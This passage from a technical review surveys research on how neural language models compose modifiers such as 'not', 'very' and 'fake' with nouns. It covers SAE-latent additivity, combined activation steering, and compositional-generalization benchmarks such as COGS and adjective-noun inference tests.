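Other studies of sentiment found similar effects, also with single modifiers. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (2015) found that a network placed "not good" and "not nice" near negative words, apparently without applying one fixed transformation for "not". In *Implicit N-grams Induced by Recurrence* (2022), "very" tended to strengthen an adjective's sentiment in recurrent networks, and "not" tended to weaken it. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) found that in GPT-2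 Small, a transformer, a word's value along a sentiment direction flips when the context negates it, but did not identify which components cause the flip.

For degree words in transformers, the closest internal test is by Lorge and Pierrehumbert (2023), in *Not wacky vs. definitely wacky*. They measured how an adverb changes the vector of the adjective after it, then compared this change with the difference between the adverbs at the two ends of a scale:

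$$\cos\big(v_{\text{old, after "very"}} - v_{\text{old}},\ v_{\text{completely}} - v_{\text{hardly}}\big)$$

They averaged the result over 40 adjectives, ranked eight degree adverbs from "hardly" to "completely", and compared the ranking with one based on dictionary definitions. The rank correlation was 0.32 for the smaller BERT model, 0.39 for the larger one and 0.64 for RoBERTa. With only eight words, even 0.64 is not statistically significant by the usual threshold. The BERT models did much better on adverbs of likelihood, such as "perhaps" and "certainly", with correlations of 0.77 and 0.88.

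The models may still represent degree despite a poor result here, because the test assumes that "very" moves every adjective in the same direction. If "very" acts as a multiplier, it would move "good" along one scale and "old" along another. The 40 adjectives also include "federal" and "military", which hardly have degrees. A test that better fits the meaning of degree words would measure whether "very hot" is further from "cold" than "hot" is.

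### What would a model have to do with "not very good"?

Human ratings show how irregular the target is. *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition* (2017) compared the ratings of words with those of phrases that contain them:

| Word | Rating alone | Rating after "never" |
|---|---|---|
| easy | 0.598 | −0.112 |
| good | 0.556 | −0.542 |
| better | 0.486 | 0.666 |

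Reversing the sign of a word's sentiment rating works well for "never good", badly for "never easy" and not at all for "never better", which people use to mean that things are excellent. Since "good", "easy" and "better" have similar ratings, no rule based only on a word's rating can predict the sentiment of all three phrases. A model has to use more of the word's meaning or store some phrases whole.

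The same paper includes "not very" in its table of negators, with an average effect of −0.961. Applying that effect to "good" gives a clearly negative score of about −0.4, so people treat "not very good" as close to "bad". But the table lists "not very" as a single negator, so it doesn't separate the effect of "very" from that of "not". The ratings also come from people, and the internal studies of negation and degree words described above don't measure what happens when a model combines the two.

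A useful experiment would compare "good", "very good", "not good" and "not very good" at the word "good", with filler words to keep its position the same. If "not" and "very" each added a fixed vector, the four vectors would form a parallelogram:

$$r(\text{not very good}) = r(\text{very good}) + r(\text{not good}) - r(\text{good})$$

A model that applied "not" to the result of "very" could depart from this pattern.

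### Almost no evidence on "fake"

Words like "fake" have received even less attention. *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?* (2025) notes that most earlier work on combining adjective and noun vectors, including Baroni and Zamparelli's, doesn't discuss privative adjectives. An exception is a 2013 study by Boleda and colleagues, which applied addition and matrix multiplication to 16 adjectives, including two that are commonly considered privative, "former" and "mock". Like Baroni and Zamparelli, they used vectors based on word statistics and studied one adjective at a time.

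Word statistics are a poor guide to these adjectives. Lorge and Pierrehumbert point out that words that share a topic but differ in logical force tend to get similar vectors. Texts about fake and real guns both mention police, shops and robberies, so the vectors for "fake gun" and "real gun" could be close together even though a fake gun can't shoot.

Newer work on transformer embeddings hasn't filled the gap. *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* used all 625 combinations of 25 adjectives and 25 nouns, but the adjectives are 12 colours, 7 materials and 6 sizes or shapes, chosen partly because their combinations with nouns have transparent meanings. The paper's support for addition therefore doesn't extend to "fake".

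The methods used to study negation could easily be applied to "fake". Researchers could average the difference in the model's activations at many nouns when "fake" precedes them instead of a filler word, add the resulting direction at a new noun, and ask the model whether the object works. The answer would have to depend on the noun, because a fake gun doesn't shoot and a fake passport isn't valid. If "fake" works like "not", the direction would only mark the object as fake, and later layers would determine which properties it lacks.

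Stacked modifiers would be a harder test. A model could mark "fake" in the same way at the word "ivory" in both "fake Malaysian ivory" and "Malaysian fake ivory". To distinguish the phrases, it would also need to represent whether "fake" applies to "Malaysian".

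## Do the effects of several features on the output add up?

Yoon and colleagues' results for "not" suggest that a feature's effect on the output depends on what later layers compute from it. So even if a model represented "old yellow shovel" as an exact sum, the effects of "old" and "yellow" on its output might not add up.

A unit in a later layer might output zero unless its input exceeds 1, and otherwise output the excess. If "old" and "yellow" each raise the input by 0.8, neither has any effect alone. Together they raise it to 1.6, and the unit outputs 0.6. Features can also make each other redundant. If a model already assigns a 99% probability to a shovel being old because of "rusty", adding "old" can raise that probability by at most one percentage point.

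*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that even the effects of two parts of one latent don't always add up. It splits a latent's contribution to the activation into two perpendicular vectors, then removes each separately and both together. For 50 influential latents in Llama 3.1 8B, removing one part increased the prediction error by a total of 0.138, and removing the other increased it by 0.589. These sum to 0.727, but removing both together increased the error by 0.825. In Pythia-70M, the separate increases summed to 1.989, more than the 1.862 from removing both together.

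### Removing latents in combination

In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala tested how well the effects of individual features predict their combined effect. They gave Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B prompts for six tasks: copying a name, making a verb agree with its subject, choosing a pronoun, recalling a fact, identifying an indirect object, and making greater-than comparisons.

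For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents at one layer and position. They removed a latent by subtracting its value times its decoder direction, and left everything else unchanged, including the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Then they ran the remaining layers and recorded one number, such as the correct verb form's logit minus the wrong one's.

Sixteen latents have 65,536 possible subsets. The researchers sampled 384 for each prompt, giving each latent an even chance of staying in. They used 256 of these to fit two models of the response *g* to a set *S* of remaining latents:

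$$g(S) \approx \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S}\theta_i$$

$$g(S) \approx \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S}\theta_i + \sum_{\substack{i<j \\ i,j \in S}}\theta_{ij}$$

The first model gives each latent one fixed effect. The pairwise model adds a correction for each pair of latents present together. The predictions were tested on the other 128 subsets.

### The additivity residual

The additivity residual is the share of the variation in the response that the best sum of single effects can't explain:

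$$\text{SAR}_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(g(S)-\hat g_1(S))^2\big]}{\text{Var}(g)}$$

Here $\hat g_1$ is the best-fitting version of the first model. Suppose "old" alone raises the response by 2, "yellow" alone raises it by 1, and both together raise it by 5:

| Features present | Response | Best sum of single effects | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| old | 2 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| yellow | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
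| both | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

The mean squared error is 0.25 and the variance is 3.5, so the residual is 0.25/3.5, or about 0.07. The residual is this low even though 2 of the 5 points appear only when both features are present, so a small residual doesn't rule out a large interaction.

A reversal produces a much higher residual. If "good" alone gives 2, "not" alone gives 0, and the two together give −2, the residual is 0.5.

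Ma and colleagues prove a theorem that connects the residual to the interactions. For two latents *i* and *j*, the interaction is

$$I_{ij} = g(\text{both}) - g(i) - g(j) + g(\text{neither})$$

while the other latents stay the same. Let $\bar I_{ij}$ be its average over all the ways of keeping or removing those others. If every latent independently has an even chance of staying in, then

$$\text{SAR}_1 = \frac{1}{\text{Var}(g)}\Big(\tfrac{1}{16}\sum_{\text{pairs}} \bar I_{ij}^2 + \tfrac{1}{64}\sum_{\text{triples}} \bar I_{ijk}^2 + \dots\Big)$$

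In the shovel example the interaction is 5 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 2, and 2²/16 gives the same 0.25 as before. Because the interactions are squared, a pair of features raises the residual whether the two reinforce or weaken each other. If the later layers respond linearly over the tested activations, every interaction is zero and so is the residual. The researchers estimate the residual from the 128 test subsets, so their figures also include a little fitting error.

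### Mostly additive, especially in later layers

The median residual was above zero in all 57 combinations of model, layer and task. At the main layer the researchers chose for each of the three models, the median ranged from 0.015 to 0.082, so single effects explained about 92% to 98% of the variation.

Those layers are all in the second half of the model. Residuals were usually higher at earlier layers, which have more computation after them. For recalling facts, the median residual fell from 0.172 at the earliest layer tested to 0.076 at the latest in Gemma, from 0.266 to 0.055 in Mistral and from 0.282 to 0.092 in Llama. Name copying in Llama was an exception, with the median rising from 0.200 to 0.256.

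The residual also depends on the size of the intervention. Subtracting only half of each latent's contribution lowered it in eight of nine cases, which makes sense because a smooth function is nearly linear over a short enough distance.

Ma and colleagues then asked whether SAE latents are special in this respect. They blended the 16 contributions into 16 new vectors that span the same space and have the same sum, using a random rotation, and repeated the experiment with these. The SAE latents had a lower median residual in all 18 combinations of model and task, but the gap varied greatly. These are some of the largest and smallest gaps:

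| Model and task | SAE latents | Rotated vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, verb agreement | 0.0218 | 0.1196 |
| Llama, greater-than | 0.0630 | 0.1776 |
| Gemma, indirect object | 0.0213 | 0.0240 |
| Mistral, greater-than | 0.0646 | 0.0656 |

This is encouraging for SAEs, given how often their directions were wrong in Barin-Pacela and colleagues' artificial tests. But part of the gap may come from a few latents with large effects. Each latent is either present or absent, so one number can describe its effect exactly, even if the model responds nonlinearly. A rotation spreads a dominant latent over many vectors, and the same nonlinearity then appears as interactions between them. Repeating the comparison with latents of similar influence would help show how much of the gap comes from these dominant latents.

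Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee additive effects either. Across six SAEs at one layer of Gemma 3 1B, the additivity residual correlated positively (0.27 to 0.43) with mistakes in predicting whether removing a set of latents would raise or lower the response. Reconstruction error had almost no correlation with these mistakes.

### How much do pairs explain?

Pairs of features accounted for much of the effect that single features did not explain, though the share varied, with about 87% for verb agreement in Mistral and 28% for greater-than comparisons in Gemma.

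The researchers also measured rank fidelity, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual responses to the test subsets. Adding pairs improved it in all 18 combinations and raised the average from 0.978 to 0.996. Because 0.978 is already high, the practical gain is mainly in choosing between subsets with similar effects. If someone used the predictions to pick the subset with the highest response, their choice would fall short of the best one by an average of 0.5% of the response range, down from 2.7% without pairs.

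The pairwise model has 137 coefficients instead of 17, which could make it more accurate whatever the extra terms represent. To test this, Ma and colleagues replaced the 120 pair terms with 120 random three-way terms. These models did worse than the pairwise model in all 18 combinations, so its advantage doesn't come only from having more coefficients.

### From active latents to modifiers

None of the six tasks tests modifiers. The researchers chose latents for their activity rather than their meaning, so some of the 16 latents might respond to the type of text or a word's position. The method also can't detect the effect of a feature that has no active latent, which is a serious limitation if a noun's latents switch off when adjectives are added.

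The results make it plausible that the effects of features for "old" and "yellow" would mostly add at a late layer, but this wouldn't show that the model combined the words by addition. By a late layer, a model might represent "not good" with a single latent for bad quality. That latent's effect could add to those of other latents even though "not" and "good" had already interacted in earlier layers.

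A high residual makes it hard to predict the model's output from single features, but it isn't necessarily a fault in the model, because modifiers such as "not" should interact with the words they modify.

One could test this directly by finding the directions for "old" and "yellow" at the word "shovel", removing neither, one or both, and measuring how much likelier the model is to answer "yellow" than "red" when asked for the shovel's colour. Removing the "old" direction should make little difference, whether or not the "yellow" direction is also removed. For "alleged former thief", the model's answer to whether the person used to steal should depend on both modifiers, so the effects of removing them should interact substantially. Ma and colleagues' formula for $I_{ij}$ would apply unchanged to both phrases.

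### Steering with several directions at once

Steering means adding directions to a model's activations to change its behaviour, as Nguyen and colleagues did with negation. Ma and colleagues tried 1,024 combinations of 16 published SAE directions meant to improve Llama 3.1 8B's answers on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. They measured accuracy on 1,400 questions, using half of the combinations for fitting and half for testing.

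The effects added up much less well here. Single effects alone left a residual of 0.642. Including pairwise effects reduced it to 0.389 and raised rank fidelity from 0.587 to 0.779. But in five of the 14 subjects, including law and physics, adding pairwise effects increased the residual. With 100 questions per subject, the pairwise model may have been fitting chance variation.

Several things could explain the contrast with the earlier results. The steering directions act at 16 different layers, so a change at layer 12 can alter how the model responds to one at layer 28. Accuracy also changes only when a different option gets the highest score, so it can jump even when the scores change smoothly. The number of directions matters too. In a smaller version of the experiment, the residual was 0.26 with six directions and 0.79 with 20, although it didn't rise steadily in between.

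### Overlap and side effects are not interactions

Two steering directions can reinforce or cancel each other before any later layer acts. *ORBIT* (2026) reports a cosine of −0.45 between the directions for "concise" and "expert", and 0.46 between those for "casual" and "empathetic". If every direction has length 1, the sum of "concise" and "expert" has a length of about 1.05, and the sum of "casual" and "empathetic" has a length of about 1.71. Two directions at right angles would have a sum of length 1.41.

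A direction can also affect behaviour it wasn't meant to change. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) found significant side effects in 33% to 50% of the behaviour pairs it tested in three models. Steering Gemma 3 4B towards more initiative affected 36 other behaviours. One pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, explained about 64% of the variation in side effects.

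The effects of two directions can add up even when the directions overlap or have side effects. When one direction lowers warmth by 10 points and another raises it by 4, their effects add exactly if using both lowers it by 6. To test this, researchers need to measure the output with neither direction, with each one alone, and with both.

In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) provide all four for Llama 2 7B Chat. They tried to make the model warmer but less sycophantic (less inclined to agree with whatever the user wants). The last row of the table below adds the two separate changes to the unsteered scores.

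| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| More warmth | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Both | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, predicted by addition | 45.5 | 31.0 |

The sycophancy direction alone lowers warmth by 35 points, and adding the two directions' separate effects predicts the joint result to within one point. The low warmth therefore doesn't require interference between the directions, which is how Ogasawara and colleagues explain it. Sycophancy differs more from the prediction, at 6 points higher, but the table gives no margins of error, so even this may not be a reliable interaction.

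Their remedy is to rewrite the activation in coordinates where each trait has its own axis. This raises warmth to 42 or 43 with the same sycophancy score. It's unclear why this works for ordinary steering, because changing one of these coordinates by some amount and converting back is mathematically the same as adding that amount of the original direction. The improvement may come from using different steering strengths.

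### A missing condition

In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) held a direction for "outgoing" at strength 1 and varied the direction for "compassionate" from −1 to 2. Extraversion changed by at most 1.2 points across five layers, while agreeableness changed by several points with each step. They conclude that the two directions are independent.

This shows that the compassion direction has little side effect on extraversion. It doesn't show that the effects on agreeableness add up, because the "outgoing" direction was always on. An earlier experiment in the same paper varied "compassionate" alone, which allows a rough comparison at the layer where steering worked best:

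| Strength of "compassionate" | Score without "outgoing" | Score with "outgoing" |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 71.8 | 85.3 |
| 0 | 90.8 | 91.0 |
| 1 | 95.9 | 96.2 |
| 2 | 97.1 | 98.4 |

At zero and above, "outgoing" makes little difference, although scores this close to 100 have little room to rise. But at −1, the compassion score falls by 19 points without "outgoing" and by 5.7 with it. If the two experiments used comparable questions, this is a large interaction, and Feng and colleagues would have missed it because they checked only extraversion.

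Differences in steering strength can also look like interaction between features. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) added three SAE directions related to philosophy of mind while a model responded to prompts about recipes, engines and tyres. Philosophical vocabulary appeared in 32 of 36 outputs with all three directions and in none of 45 with just one of them at the same coefficient. But three unit vectors at right angles have a sum about 1.7 times as long as one alone, so the joint intervention may have had a stronger effect only because it was larger. A fair comparison has to match the total size of the change as well as the coefficient.

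### Is the best joint direction a sum?

In *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a direction for two personality dimensions together, instead of combining two separate directions and measuring the result. They scored more than 2,100 fictional characters on eight dimensions, such as logical analysis and exploring possibilities. They then had a model play the ten characters with the highest combined scores on the two dimensions and the ten with the lowest, and took the difference between the two groups' average activations. They found the directions for single dimensions the same way.

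The researchers approximated each joint direction with a weighted sum of its two single directions and measured the length of what was left over. The joint directions had length 1.

| Model | Matching directions | Unrelated directions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.19 | 0.38 |

These are averages over 12 pairs of dimensions. A leftover length of 0.38 means that the sum accounts for about 86% of the joint direction's squared length. Gemma's lower figures don't necessarily mean that its directions combine better, because unrelated directions also fit better in Gemma, and for half of the pairs one direction accounts for nearly all of the fit.

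The remaining 14% in Llama could represent something specific to the combination, but it could also be sampling noise, because each direction comes from only 20 characters. Estimating the joint direction again from different characters would show how much it varies by chance. Zai and colleagues didn't steer the models with the fitted sums, so they don't know whether the leftover part changes the models' behaviour.

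## Do models that compose internally also handle new combinations correctly?

Researchers were testing models on new combinations well before they could examine the models' internals. In 2018, Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, on SCAN, a set of commands in which "jump twice" means "jump jump". They withheld some combinations from training, tested the networks on them, and concluded that the networks lacked human-like systematicity. By 2020, newer designs had done much better on most of SCAN's tests, but barely better on commands longer than those in training.

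SCAN covers very little English grammar. *COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) tests whether a model can translate ordinary English sentences into logical formulas. The formula for "A cat smiled" means that there is a cat and a smiling event whose agent is the cat. An answer counts only if it matches the correct formula exactly.

Kim and Linzen trained a transformer and two LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, from scratch on 24,155 examples with deliberate gaps. In training, modifiers appear only on objects, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate", while the test puts them on subjects, as in "The cake on the table burned". Prepositional phrases nest up to two levels deep in training and three to twelve in the test.

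| Test | Transformer | LSTM, both directions | LSTM, one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds of sentence | 96% | 99% | 99% |
| All new combinations | 35% | 16% | 32% |
| Active verb used in the passive | 99% | 45% | 48% |
| Object noun used as a subject | 87% | 28% | 51% |
| Modifier moved from object to subject | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Deeper prepositional phrases | 0% | 0% | 2% |

The models could often handle familiar words in new positions, but almost never familiar phrase structures. When Kim and Linzen gave 100 training examples for each withheld word instead of one, the transformer's overall score on new combinations rose to 63%, but its score on modified subjects stayed at zero. A transformer about five times as large did worse on average, at 20%, and its results varied greatly between training runs.

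Part of the failure on more deeply nested phrases comes from length. In about 90% of these errors, the model ended its formula too early. Even on familiar kinds of sentence, the transformer got only 13% right when the formula was longer than 95 tokens. The LSTMs got 68% of those right, so length can't explain most of their failure. Length also doesn't explain the failure on modified subjects, since sentences like "The cake on the table burned" are short.

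COGS nests modifiers rather than stacking them. In "the ball in the bottle on the table on the floor", the bottle is on the table and the table is on the floor, so no noun has more than one modifier. The failures on COGS therefore aren't direct evidence about stacked modifiers, as in "old yellow shovel".

Adults do make the kind of generalisation that COGS tests, although they already know a language and the COGS models are trained from scratch. Kim and Smolensky (2024) taught adults an artificial language in which modifiers appeared in only one position. The adults tended to use modifiers in new positions too, even when their knowledge of English biased them against the resulting structures. Children hear a few modified subjects, so they don't have to generalise from none. Kim and Linzen found 13 in a corpus of speech to children, compared with over 100 modified objects.

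### A better network inside the network

In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka (2025) looked at what happens inside a model during tests like these. They trained small transformers from scratch because pretraining text is full of modified subjects. The models either translated English into Japanese or produced logical formulas. In the 80,000 training examples, modifiers appeared only on direct objects. One test had modifiers on indirect objects ("The friend gave the girl in the room a hat"), and the other had them on subjects.

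After training, the researchers searched each model for a subnetwork that did better on the new pattern. The search keeps the model's weights fixed and learns which ones to switch off.

| Task | Indirect object: whole model | Indirect object: subnetwork | Subject: whole model | Subject: subnetwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 47.0% | 91.4% | 0.0% | 57.0% |
| Logical formulas | 55.3% | 91.2% | 0.1% | 12.4% |

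Five years after COGS, a transformer trained from scratch still got almost nothing right on modified subjects. The subnetworks suggest that it didn't completely lack the ability, but the search for them used examples of the withheld pattern. The subnetworks were tested on different sentences, but choosing which weights to keep is still a form of training. Running the same search on an untrained network would show how much that choice contributes to the results.

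Kumon and Yanaka then used a method called LEACE to remove grammatical information from the activations. LEACE changes the activations as little as possible while ensuring that no linear classifier can recover a chosen set of labels. Removing all information about where phrases begin and end reduced the subnetworks' accuracy to almost zero, so the subnetworks do depend on grammar.

Another test removed only the information about modifiers on indirect objects. If the subnetwork built sentences from their grammatical parts, it should then have failed on every modified indirect object. Accuracy fell, but by much less than when all the phrase information was removed. Kumon and Yanaka conclude that the subnetwork has a second solution that doesn't depend on grammatical structure. They found that this solution was in place by about epoch 200 of 500, while the subnetwork's translation accuracy kept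 improving after that.

This conclusion is plausible but not certain. A model that composes could have one feature for "modified phrase" and another for "indirect object", which later layers could combine. Removing the information a linear classifier can detect about the combination might still leave enough of each feature for those layers to use.

The subnetwork's errors on modified subjects seem to have a simpler cause. It had apparently learned to associate modifiers with direct objects, the only place it had seen them. Removing the information about modifiers on direct objects considerably improved its accuracy on modified subjects, especially for logical formulas.

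Kumon and Yanaka added training sentences with relative clauses on both direct and indirect objects, but still no prepositional phrases on indirect objects. Accuracy on the withheld pattern improved by about 40% in both tasks. Most of the gain disappeared when they removed the information about modified indirect objects, so the model was probably using the grammatical structure. In COGS, by contrast, extra examples of words helped only with words.

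### Is a counterfeit scarf still a scarf?

Pretrained models have seen modifiers in every position, so researchers need to test them on new combinations of words rather than new positions. Ross, Davidson and Kim (2024), in *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?*, used 798 adjective-noun pairs made from 12 adjectives and 102 nouns. Six of the adjectives, including "fake" and "counterfeit", are traditionally classed as privative, and the other six, including "useful" and "homemade", as subsective. For each pair, people had rated a question such as "Is a counterfeit scarf still a scarf?" on a five-point scale from "Definitely not" to "Definitely yes".

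Of the 798 pairs, 180 never occur in C4, a large collection of web text. The researchers treat these 180 as new to both people and models. The models' training data isn't public, so it may contain some of them.

The human ratings support Partee's doubts about a privative class of adjectives. People generally accept that a fake watch is a watch, but not that a counterfeit dollar bill is a dollar bill. A fake crowd is still a crowd if it is made up of paid actors, but not if it is made up of painted dummies.

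In the first experiment, each question came with a short story that determined the answer. Llama 3 70B, Qwen 2 72B and Mixtral did about as well as people, and nearly every model did as well on new pairs as on frequent ones. This is encouraging, but only six of the 28 pairs were new, and a model can sometimes answer from the story alone. For example, if the story describes mannequins in winter coats, a model can work out that they aren't a crowd without knowing how "fake" changes the meaning of "crowd".

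The second experiment removed the stories and used all 798 pairs. People disagree about many of these pairs, so Ross and colleagues used the Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare the distribution of human ratings with the probabilities a model gave to the five answers. The divergence is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

| Source of the answers | Typically privative | Typically subsective | All pairs |
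|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Same probability for all five answers | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| One fixed answer per class of adjective | 0.71 | 0.12 | 0.40 |

Llama 3 70B is closest to people overall, and it does equally well on new and frequent pairs. But nearly all of its advantage comes from subsective adjectives, where always answering "Definitely yes" already does well. On privative adjectives, the real test of composition, it is further from the human ratings than an even spread of probability over the five answers. An even spread is hard to beat because people disagree so much about "fake", and there may be no good reason to expect one model's probabilities to match the spread of opinion in a population. Even so, the 0.17 is weaker evidence of composition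 than it looks.

The models' clearest mistakes are on unusual pairs. People's ratings for whether a homemade cat is a cat range from "Definitely not" to "Probably yes", but Llama 3 70B was confident that it is. When asked to write 12 stories about each pair and answer the question for each story, the model wrote about knitted and cardboard cats, and its divergence from people on this pair fell from 1.00 to 0.33. So it could work out what a homemade cat is likely to be, even though its direct answer didn't reflect this. But the share of pairs with a divergence below 0.25 fell from 75.3% to 61.4%, so the stories weren't a general solution.

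### Could analogy do the same job?

A model might not need to combine "counterfeit" with "scarf" at all. It could remember that a counterfeit watch is a watch, note that scarves and watches are both accessories, and give the same answer. The same researchers tested this possibility in *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?*

The researchers built a program that stores the human ratings for the 279 most frequent pairs. Given a new pair, it finds up to five stored pairs with similar words and predicts the new pair's rating from theirs. On the 180 new pairs, its predictions diverged from human ratings by 0.25 at best, compared with 0.17 for Llama 3 70B. The program and Llama also did well and poorly on different pairs, and the program's errors accounted for only about 12% of the variation in Llama's.

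They also asked 143 people to answer by analogy. The participants found an analogy in only 56.4% of cases, and sometimes it misled them. Most homemade things are real examples of their kind, so people who used an analogy were much more likely to accept homemade money as money.

This is good evidence against simple analogy. But a language model has read far more than 279 phrases, and the program might close some of the gap if it had a larger memory. Analogy and composition also aren't sharply distinct. One participant's analogy for "false impression" was "wrong interpretation", which is hard to find without first working out what a false impression is.

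### The same models, inside and out

The experiments on adjective pairs measure only answers. Dhar and colleagues tested both the answers and the internal activations of 12 models, with a base version, an instruction-tuned version and a larger version from each of four families. They used three tasks:

- AddOne asks whether a sentence still implies the original when an adjective is added. "The runner set a new record" implies that the runner set a record, but "The alleged thief was arrested" doesn't imply that a thief was arrested.
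- PLANE contains the inferences about red cars and small elephants, with 60,012 examples for training and 2,016 for testing.
- COMPCOMB has 45 handmade sets of three words, such as "coat", "trenchcoat" and "turncoat". The model has to choose which of the last two is closer in meaning to the first.

The models' performance varied widely. The smaller Llama 2's score on AddOne fell from 77.97 to 18.01 after instruction tuning. On COMPCOMB, where guessing would score about 50%, CodeLlama 7B got 95.56% right and Gemma 2 9B got 45.19%. On that task, larger models did worse than smaller ones in all four families. But probes trained on the models' activations did better than a random baseline in every family. Dhar and colleagues conclude that language models reliably develop compositional representations but don't consistently use them to answer correctly.

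Three models score 78.49 on AddOne, and five score 33.33 on PLANE. A model would get these scores by giving the same answer to every question.

The tasks use weighted F1. For each possible answer, F1 combines precision (how often the model is right when it gives that answer) and recall (how many of the cases with that answer it finds). The weighted score averages the two F1 values according to how common each answer is. If a share *p* of the questions have the answer "yes" and the model always says "yes", its precision is *p* and its recall is 1. Its F1 for "no" is zero, so

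$$\text{weighted F1} = p\cdot\frac{2p}{1+p} = \frac{2p^2}{1+p}$$

Always giving the most common of two answers yields a weighted F1 score of 33.33% if the answers are equally common, and 78.49% if 330 of 387 examples share an answer. AddOne's validation set has 387 examples. The paper doesn't give the share of each answer, so this isn't proof, but two matches to two decimal places are unlikely to be a coincidence.

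If that is what happened, no model did better on AddOne than a constant answer, since none scored above 78.49. On PLANE, the best model scored 42.67, while random guessing would score about 50. A model that always gave the less common answer on AddOne would score about 4, so large drops there may not show a loss of ability. When Llama 2 fell from 77.97 to 18.01, it may have changed the answer it usually gave without getting better or worse at combining adjectives with nouns.

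The probe results are steadier, but they don't show that the representations are compositional. On AddOne, always giving the same answer would score well above random guessing, which would score about 57, so a probe could beat a random baseline without learning anything about adjectives. It could also learn that "alleged" usually means "no" and "red" usually means "yes", which only requires identifying the adjective. Testing the probes on adjectives missing from their training data would help rule this out.

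The comparison also favours the probes, because they learn from labelled examples of the task and the prompted models don't. This alone could make the probes more accurate and more stable. The COMPCOMB test checks whether the vector for "coat" is closer to "trenchcoat" than to "turncoat", without using a probe. "Coat" could be closer to "trenchcoat" simply because the two words occur in similar texts. So this study doesn't show a gap between good representations and poor answers, although there may be one.

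### When scale is enough

A larger transformer didn't help on COGS, but it was trained on data with the same gaps. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) increased both network size and the variety of combinations in training. Most of their experiments used multilayer perceptrons, which are plain networks without attention.

Their main task has a set of *M* modules, each with its own matrix Θ. A combination selects up to *K* of them, gives each a strength *z* between 0.5 and 1, and defines the function

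$$f_z(x) = \Omega\,\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{k} z_k\,\Theta_k\, x\Big)$$

where ReLU sets negative values to zero and Ω is a matrix shared by all combinations. The network receives an input *x* and a description of the combination, and has to produce the right output for combinations that were missing from its training data. With 16 modules taken three at a time, there are 560 possible selections, even before the strengths vary.

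The number of combinations the network needed in training grew more slowly than the total number of combinations. Given enough data, larger networks also did better on new combinations, although they had more capacity to memorise the ones seen in training. Redhardt and colleagues prove that a network can approximate the whole family with a number of neurons that grows only linearly with the number of modules, whereas memorising every combination would take exponentially more. The proof does not show that training will find such a network.

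The training data has to meet several conditions:

- Every module must appear in training.
- The modules must not split into groups that never mix. If "old" and "yellow" appeared only with each other, and "rusty" and "broken" only with each other, the network might not learn how to combine "old" with "rusty".
- No module should be very rare. Making a few modules unusually common did no harm, but making a few unusually rare reduced accuracy.

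Apart from one test of stacked phrases, this is the only work in this section in which several modules change the same thing at once, as stacked modifiers do. But the modules combine by addition, so their order makes no difference, and the task is much more like "old yellow shovel" than "alleged former thief". The data is also artificial rather than language, because nobody knows the full set of parts and combinations behind real text. For the same reason, it is hard to check whether a language model's training data meets the conditions.

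### Does internal structure predict behaviour?

Redhardt and colleagues also trained linear decoders to recover the active modules from the network's hidden layers. Across different amounts of data, network sizes and ways of describing the combination, networks did better on new combinations when the decoders recovered their modules more accurately. In one version, the network had to infer the modules from a few input-output examples. A linear decoder couldn't recover the modules from the examples, but it could recover them from the third hidden layer with an R² of 0.90, and the network scored 0.97 on new combinations.

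In another version, the input description simply listed the modules and their strengths, but networks that failed on new combinations still lost this information in their deeper layers. The researchers found a similar correlation in four image generators, which were more likely to combine concepts correctly in tasks where a decoder could recover those concepts from the generators' activations.

Some of this correlation is unavoidable. If different combinations require different outputs, a network that gets nearly all of them right must have enough information to tell them apart, as Redhardt and colleagues prove. The information also tends to be linear, which the proof does not guarantee. Missing information is therefore a good predictor of failure, but readable information doesn't reliably predict success. Zhou and colleagues' models computed something useful about "not" and still often gave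 the wrong answer. Kumon and Yanaka's model contained weights that could handle over 90% of modified indirect objects, but the full model handled about half.

Good answers don't guarantee a compositional mechanism either, if Kumon and Yanaka are right about their subnetwork's second solution. The strongest evidence for a link would be that improving the internal structure also improves the answers. An and Du tried this by penalising homomorphism error during training, and accuracy rose, but their measure has too many problems to show that better composition was the cause.

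Nearly all the language tests above use one modifier per noun. *Is "My Favorite New Movie" My Favorite Movie?* (Lyu, Hua and colleagues, 2022) is the exception, with three inference tasks about phrases with stacked modifiers. "My new favorite movie" is my favorite movie, but "my favorite new movie" may only be the new movie I like best. The leading transformers of the time scored around chance. Those models are old now, but this is still a good test of stacking because the two phrases contain the same words in a different order.
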